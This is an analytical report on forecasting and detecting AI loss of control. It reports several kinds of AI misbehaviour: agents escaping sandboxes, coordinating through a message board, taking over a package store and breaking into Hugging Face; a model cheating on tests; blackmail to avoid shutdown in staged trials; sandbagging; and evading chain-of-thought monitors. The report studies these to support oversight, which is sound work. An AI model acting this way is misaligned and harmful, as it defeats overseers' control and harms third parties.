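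The institute addresses its framework to policymakers and the AI industry, but does not name a body that would receive reports, set the level and tell others what to do. It cites the UK's terrorism threat levels as a model, which security staff use to decide how much protection they need. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 could give the Department of Energy a similar role in the United States, because it lists loss of control among the incidents that the department may need to evaluate. Until some body has the job, K has no clear meaning for the public, because nobody in particular is responsible for knowing its level.

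The institute admits that an AI system may escape control in a way nobody has listed, and that by level 4 such systems may already be in wide use. They may also act faster than people can respond. Verma makes the more modest claim that the levels help policymakers, who cannot be expected to master the technical detail, ask the right questions and judge when to step in.

### How a capability threshold works

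AI companies have gone further in deciding who does what. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle serious risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the frameworks rely on "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a stated level of ability, then the developer will take a stated action. A typical framework works like this:

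1. The developer describes a threat, such as an agent that breaks into a hospital's network without human help.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic, and chooses tests to measure that ability.
3. It sets an alert level below the threshold, because models may improve between one test and the next.
4. It says which safeguards a model needs at the threshold. These might be better protection against theft, closer monitoring, limits on who can use the model, or a halt to development.
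5. Once the safeguards are in place, it assesses the remaining risk. Some developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

The safety margin in the third step depends on a forecast. Suppose agents become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The developer tests its models every three months and needs another three to install safeguards. A model could pass the alert level the day after a test, so the margin has to cover six months of progress. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months, so the alert level should be 40 ÷ 1.8, or about 22 hours.

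If the length actually doubles every four months, models will go from 22 hours to 40 in about three and a half months, and the safeguards could be two and a half months late. The margin is also too small if the tests detect only half of what a model can do, because a model that scores 22 hours can then manage 44 and is already past the 40-hour threshold.

Frameworks differ in what they cover and what the developer promises to do. Bengio and colleagues compared them as they stood at the end of 2025, and the table shows six of the entries.

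| Developer | Abilities or risks most relevant to autonomy | Strongest stated response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber ability, AI self-improvement | Halt development until safeguards meet the highest standard |
| Anthropic | Autonomous AI research | Strict safeguards at safety level 3, with level 4 and above not yet defined |
| Meta | Cyber ability | Stop development |
| Microsoft | Cyber ability, advanced autonomy | Further review and safeguards |
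| Magic | Cyber ability, autonomous replication, automated AI research | Add safeguards or halt development |
| Naver | Loss of control | Do not deploy |

The same agent could therefore trigger a halt at one company and a review at another. Anthropic's undefined levels are a particular weakness, because a developer that has not yet decided what the next level requires has not shortened R for models that reach it.

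### OpenAI's levels and the Hugging Face break-in

As the table suggests, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no levels for autonomy, so OpenAI had no autonomy level to declare before the break-in. The nearest category it covers is AI self-improvement, but an agent can break into a server without being good at AI research.

The framework has two levels for cyber ability. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards and security controls. It is Critical if it could open unprecedented routes, and OpenAI then promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a model it was launching as High in February 2026, as a precaution. The first model it named Critical was GPT-6 Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

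The break-in, on 11–13 July, came roughly five months after the first declaration of High cyber ability and about seven weeks before the first declaration of Critical ability. OpenAI identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Sol came after the first High model and presumably had the same level. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a level for the unreleased model before the break-in, but the level cannot have been Critical, because no model had yet been given that level. When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it would discuss the incident with its safety committees under the framework once its review was complete.

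The agents were taking the sort of test that such a framework depends on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as routine testing to measure the cyber ability of a research model that only OpenAI used. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported at the time. A threshold that leads to restrictions on customers does not contain a model while its developer is still testing whether the model has crossed it.

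*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the agents' ability to carry out the attack should not have surprised anyone. The attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, but expert assessments and cyber tests had already suggested that leading models could manage something like it. The newsletter treats the agents' choice to attack, which they made to cheat on a test, as a separate matter. Measurements of ability had given fair warning of what the agents could do, but they could not show whether the agents would do it.

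Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the technical report, says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Stopping the tests would probably have taken a day or so, which means OpenAI had weeks of usable warning and Hugging Face had none. This is fair evidence for the view that warning has to be organised. A rule that any sandbox escape halts all cyber testing until engineers have found the hole would have forced a response to the early signs. OpenAI either had no such rule or did not enforce it.

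### Whether the tests can be trusted

Critics object that thresholds rely on tests, which can understate what a model can do. Testers with little time or limited access miss some abilities, and a test that leading models have nearly mastered cannot measure much further improvement. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which adds to the problem.

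Defenders of thresholds reply that a developer can treat doubt as a reason to act. In 2025, several developers applied the stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's first High declaration for cyber ability was a precaution of this kind. Such precautions protect people against some of the tests' mistakes but make a declaration less informative. If a developer can never rule anything out, all its models will end up at the same level, and outsiders will not be able to tell which deserve more concern.

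Testers can also remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, so that it shows everything it can do. OpenAI did this in July. It is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it also removes one of the barriers to a real attack. The obvious remedy is to build the sandbox for the highest capability level the model might have, instead of the level its developer has declared. This would be expensive, and a developer competing to release its next model has a reason to spend less on it.

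### Who sets the threshold

Developers also set the thresholds that are meant to restrain them, choosing the threat, the test, the pass mark and the response. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. They also found little evidence about how well these practices reduce risk in the real world, partly because few people report or monitor incidents.

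A developer can also rewrite its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

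A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the danger may arrive at nearly the same time, perhaps from a less careful developer. But the change makes the pledge weakest when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would be most useful. It also makes the response depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals' progress, including progress on models that nobody outside those companies has seen. Before the change, an outsider who knew a model's test results and safeguards could have checked whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

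Defenders can point out that the public learned of the retreat because the promise was in writing. A company that had never published a threshold could have made the same decision without anyone noticing. This advantage is real but modest, because noticing a broken or diluted promise does not restore it.

A stronger reply is to give someone outside the company the power to set or enforce the rule. Some researchers want outside auditors and common standards because they doubt that companies can govern themselves. The EU and California have begun to make parts of the voluntary frameworks legally binding, mostly by requiring companies to disclose risks and explain how they manage them. A law could also set the threshold itself, but that brings back the evidence dilemma, because legislators would have to choose a level of ability and a test while both are changing quickly.

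### What OpenAI changed after July

The changes OpenAI set out in its August 2026 technical report mostly concern how its models behave, which its thresholds barely covered. The company said it was improving its monitoring and alerts, doing more to align its models at each stage of training, and auditing the results. It was also centralising its response to incidents. This last change most directly addresses the failure Axios described, in which signs appeared weeks before the break-in but did not lead anyone to stop the tests.

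OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. An agent planning to leave its sandbox may write the plan there, giving its developer a few seconds or minutes to stop it. Research cited by the Institute for Security and Technology found that models do not always disclose their real reasoning in this text, although hiding it tends to require detailed strategies or repeated practice.

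Developers can accidentally give models that practice. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to produce text that gets past the monitor while the unwanted behaviour continues. A developer that wants to keep this source of warning may have to avoid training its models directly on what the monitor finds, even when such training would stop the alerts.

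## Whether autonomous ability grows steadily enough to forecast

The alert levels in developers' safety frameworks depend on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and so does any estimate of A, the month of a serious act. If models improve steadily, people can narrow A to a range of dates, but a sudden jump in ability would make the earlier trend almost useless for estimating it.

The best-known curve of autonomous ability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The curve has risen fairly steadily for years, but it is a poor guide to the next few months, and for much of 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to show where the strongest models fell on it.

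### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. To find a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, METR takes four steps:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. The easiest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.
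2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, that mean is 4 hours. Where nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.
3. It has each model attempt each task several times, as an agent with tools.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

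The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting h to 12 hours and β to 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Those values give a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is only about 1 hour 11 minutes.

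An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half its attempts at tasks that take people 12 hours, so a company could not safely hand over every such job. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 12 hours is closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time needed by someone who already knows the project, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

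Ability also varies between kinds of work. One of the measure's designers, in a note for METR (2026), said that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see poorly. If that ratio still held for Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on such tasks. An invoice agent that has to click through a bank's website could be far less capable than its software horizon suggests.

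### From minutes to hours

The table shows the main steps in METR's series. The 95% interval is the range the estimate would usually fall in if METR drew a different set of similar tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
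| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five estimates come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected an error in its method. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

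The time horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in less than three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. No single model's confidence interval is wide enough to cast doubt on growth that large.

The speed of growth is harder to pin down. In January, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Press reports, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), now often quote one doubling every four months, which is close to the middle estimate.

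Progress may have sped up, but the measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. With the new set, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

METR then found a mistake. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow and exaggerated the horizons of strong models. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing this had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and went on to test how much other reasonable choices would matter. Most of them lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6:

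- Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from a few tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Pretending that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes cut it from 12 hours to 9. A better record produced a lower score because occasional failures on easy tasks force the curve to slope gently, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks.
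- Allowing for errors in the human times would cut it by perhaps 25% to 40%. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

### A forecast from November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. The forecasts below extrapolate from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to Opus 4.6's release date, using METR's January doubling times. With a doubling time of 89 days, for example, the forecast is 320 × 2^(73/89), or about 565 minutes.

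| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast if the correction lowers the starting figure by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 131 days | 7.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR's corrected estimate was about 12 hours, above all of these forecasts. Ability appears to have jumped ahead of even the fastest trend, but the last column makes the gap larger because the 320-minute figure is uncorrected and the 12-hour estimate is corrected.

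However, the evidence for a jump is weak. Every forecast in the table falls within the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate without the published tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is between the two slower forecasts in the middle column. METR reported 320 minutes for the older model and 719 for the newer one, which gives a doubling time of about 62 days. With the lower estimate for the newer model, the doubling time is about 170 days, assuming that leaving out the published tasks would barely change the older model's estimate, as was true of most models.

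Time horizons were expected to grow between 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold over the 73 days, but METR's confidence intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction and are now wider. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released a few days before Claude Opus 4.5, to be on trend at 162 minutes. Its interval of 75 to 350 minutes included the estimates for almost every leading model of the previous nine months. A claim that a single new model is on or off trend therefore carries little information.

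In forecasts several years ahead, measurement error matters less and disagreement about the rate of growth matters more. Suppose that serious autonomous acts become possible at a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This is an assumption, since nobody knows which horizon would be dangerous. Starting from 12 hours on 5 February 2026, models would reach 167 hours after 3.8 doublings, in January 2027 at the fastest rate, June 2027 at the middle one and February 2028 at the slowest. If a government had started preparing the hypothetical 16-month law on the day Claude Opus 4.6 came out, its usable warning would be about −5, 0 or +8 months, respectively.

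The METR note on limitations reported that the original paper's trend put the month-long horizon in 2030 and that the paper had done well. It also warned that much longer forecasts depend on whether the growth itself accelerates. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one parameter for this acceleration could move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

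### Smooth measures and abrupt ones

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used data up to December 2025 and estimated growth at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the rate before April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the forecast for early September 2026 would have been about 166. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and it scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's later estimate of the growth rate was similar, at 14 points a year.

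Few forecasts of AI progress have worked so well. But an average of many tests hides jumps in any one of them, so a sudden gain in cyber ability might move the overall figure by only a point or two. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Nobody can say, either, what score would show that an agent can break into a hospital's computer network.

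ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up on 3 September. A forecaster in March could not have extrapolated this rise, because the test was new and the scores were too close to zero to show a trend.

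The UK's AI Security Institute has measured a trend in cyber ability, an area much closer to serious autonomous acts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute later shortened that doubling time, and by the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the newest models were above even the faster trend. A defender who assumed a doubling every eight months would expect task length to grow 1.7-fold in half a year, but if it doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold.

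The institute also tests abilities that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without help, such as obtaining computing power. Models passed under 5% of these tests in 2023 and over 60% in 2025. A model that passes most of the tests might still fail at the whole job. If self-replication took six steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would succeed about 5% of the time (0.6^6). At 95% a step, it would succeed about 74% of the time.

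People who check such a measure only once every two years will see a jump even if it rose steadily in between. More frequent testing would fix that, but several other causes of apparent suddenness would remain.

### How steady improvement can look sudden

The debate over whether AI abilities grow steadily enough to forecast began with language models of the GPT-3 generation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it but smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their examples, performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for instance, could hardly do simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

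*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many apparently sudden gains in ability largely to scoring. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right. When the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two harsh scoring rules.

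This helps forecasters, who can often find a gradual measure of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. It is less reassuring for potential victims, because an all-or-nothing measure is often the right one for harm. A bank cares whether an intruder got in, and an attack that completed 80% of its steps did no damage.

Long tasks have the same effect even without strict grading. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each step has the same independent chance of success, and one failure ruins the attempt. The chance that the attack succeeds is then the chance of completing a single step, raised to the 20th power.

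| Chance of success per step | Average number of errors in 20 steps | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 97% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

If an attack takes 20 steps, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 70% to 80% barely increases its chance of completing the attack, so someone who counted only completed attacks would report almost no progress. Raising the rate from 90% to 99% increases the share of attacks it completes from about one in eight to four in five. The error rate per step might have fallen by the same proportion every few months. An evaluator who recorded the individual steps would have expected the jump, which is a strong argument for scoring partial progress in tests of dangerous abilities.

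Real agents can recover from some errors, which makes the rise even steeper. If an agent that fails 10% of its steps learns to notice and repair half of those failures, its effective reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its chance of completing the attack triples. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

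An agent's ability can also change while its model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% on a second set-up, which the ARC Prize Foundation also ran but which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Tracking the underlying model's progress would not have predicted the difference. METR found smaller effects when it ran the same models and tasks on two general-purpose testing systems. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the first system and 78 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on the first and 164 on the second.

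These tools can appear long after a model is released, and people other than the developer can build them. A test before release therefore shows only what an agent can do with the tools available at the time. If someone later writes a program that checks each step and repeats the failed ones, the agent may suddenly move down the table above.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it delivered at once. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported that the group had examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive, and the first non-stop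 flight across the Atlantic.

Jumps of this size therefore happen, but not often. Ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how often, since AI Impacts went looking for likely examples. As with AI, whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. For example, AI Impacts did not find clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar.

By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was a small surprise. Its 12-hour time horizon was about 0.8 of a doubling above what the slowest trend predicted, or about five months of progress at that trend's pace. No jump in METR's series so far has come close to a century of progress in a day.

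A five-month jump can still matter to people with little time. Someone who needs 16 months to prepare and expects the serious act in 20 has four months to spare, so the jump would leave them a month late. Brooks, who expects decades of notice, could ignore it. Christiano's "slow" takeoff leaves only a few years, so several such jumps could use up much of his margin.

### Trends inside the companies

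Most public trends include only models that outsiders can test. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own data, including results from unreleased models, to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible.

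When METR plotted every model, including three internal ones, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.) METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

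In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Epoch's steady 14 or 15 points a year need not contradict METR, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any developer, while METR examined one company and included its unreleased models. If both are right, the public trend can stay steady for a while after the private one has accelerated.

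The report changed several forecasts, including those in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. The group forecasts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which would exist roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Five days after the report, everyone in the group expected it in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A forecast that can move by a year or more in a week is an unreliable basis for scheduling a 16-month response, although the shift toward earlier dates is a reason to start sooner.

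Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. Nathan Witkin had already complained in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and unrepresentative. METR's designers acknowledge that, unlike much real work, their tasks involve no other agents, seldom punish a mistake and rarely require an agent to limit its use of resources.

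OpenAI's figures support Naam about the level of ability. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October. On METR's tasks, leading models had achieved about the same success rate on work that takes humans 12 hours or more. But OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress has not stalled, because the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

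The messiness of real work gives some protection against autonomous agents, and people who rely only on METR's chart may underestimate that protection. It is probably weaker against hacking than against, for example, an agent that tries to run a company. An intruder finds out immediately whether a password works, so hacking resembles the easily checked tasks on which developers can train models most effectively.

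### When the tests run out

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the strongest models failed. In its progress report for February, it called the expanded set "nearly saturated". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* noted that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. At the top of the range, a model's score can depend on a few attempts.

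METR started to rely on other evidence. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) examined it using five demanding tasks over ten working days. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tests can show whether a model is likely to speed up AI research, but they do not directly extend the series of measurements that began with GPT-2.

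On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, aptly titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor, who compares AI to electricity, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

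Harder tasks do not help if a model passes them by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that OpenAI later linked to the Hugging Face break-in. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on its standard set-up. Sol exploited flaws in the test environment and used methods that the tasks did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

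| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 13 to 30 months of progress at the doubling times METR had published in January. None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously correct. Counting it as failure ignores the skill it took, which might be just what an agent needs to leave a sandbox. Counting it as success credits Sol with completing long tasks that it may have been unable to do honestly. Discarding the attempts removes several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model.

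METR concluded from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI ability, that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models. Epoch's index later supported this, placing Sol at 162, two points behind Claude Fable 5.1. But when evaluators use the trend to interpret an ambiguous result, they can't also use that result as an independent check on the trend, and they could mistake a real, sudden jump in ability for cheating.

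## Whether smaller unauthorised acts come before serious ones

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests in June 2026, and in July agents running on Sol and a more capable model broke into Hugging Face. People who trust gradual improvement expect roughly this order, in which small unauthorised acts alert someone before a large one happens. Their critics expect that the small acts won't happen or that no one will recognise them.

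The record can't settle this directly, because nobody has documented a serious act, meaning one that causes great damage that is hard to contain. The break-in comes closest. California alleges that it occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That is far short of a national emergency, but the break-in can stand in for a serious act because investigators have reconstructed the months before it in unusual detail.

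### Staged tests and an unplanned case

Researchers had already seen lesser acts in 2025, mostly in tests designed to provoke them. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 leading models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

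The researchers deliberately gave the models few harmless options, so these rates do not show how often an office assistant would try blackmail. They knew of no such case in real use. In a variant that had the model consider whether the scenario was a test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the trials where it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test.

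In December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported an unstaged case in the paper introducing its agent ROME. During training, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though its task required neither. The team learned of this from a firewall alert and at first suspected an ordinary security problem.

The 2026 incidents resembled ROME more than the blackmail tests. Those tests showed that models would misbehave under pressure, but the later agents did not threaten anyone. Like ROME, they misused the computers around them while training or taking a test, and staff first noticed through a security alert that had several possible explanations.

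### Nine weeks of overstepping at OpenAI

In 2026, many of OpenAI's agents trained in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could use a shared login to install software from a package store inside the company's network. OpenAI reconstructed in its technical report how the store became a way out of the sandboxes.

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file wrote a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.

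On 13 May, an agent that had permission to browse the web used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for its missing file. On 26 May, other agents used exposed logins to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected with the July breach, although agents also used exposed logins in that breach.

The table lists what the agents did alongside what OpenAI's staff saw and did. According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent first wrote a file to the store on 20 April, so the overstepping may have begun before 8 May.

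| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get out through the store and began leaving notes | No response that OpenAI describes |
| About 26 May | Reached the open internet through the store | An internal team noticed the message board and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Responders investigated an alert and let the test continue |
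| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the agents, and they stopped the test |

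### What staff saw and what they decided

According to OpenAI, in late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's account does not describe any decision that followed.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. California alleges that OpenAI took the activity for part of the evaluation, which would be an easy mistake when hundreds of agents had been told to hack something.

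On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that amounted to a takeover of the store. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's maker. Then the tests resumed. Staff had treated the takeover as a software fault and fixed it competently, but the fix did not settle whether the agents would look for another fault. The agents found another way out within about a day.

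26 May and 11 July are 46 days apart. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, about a day after the alert that finally led to action. It took six days from that alert to stop all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. If staff had responded as quickly to the earlier signs, the usable warning in days, calculated as W = A − K − R, would have been as follows.

| Sign | Days before the break-in | W if the response takes 1 day | W if the response takes 6 days |
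|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed internet access, about 26 May | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Network alert, 27 June | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Takeover of the store, 5 July | 6 | 5 | 0 |

These figures overstate OpenAI's chances. Staff moved fast on 20 July partly because they had just learned that another company was a victim, and people rarely react that quickly to an odd log entry. Stopping one test would also have left the model with the same tendencies the next time someone ran it.

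OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It gives several reasons why they did not. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that communication between agents mattered. The company had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research runs. Incidents like this one also did not fit neatly under safety or security, which different teams handle.

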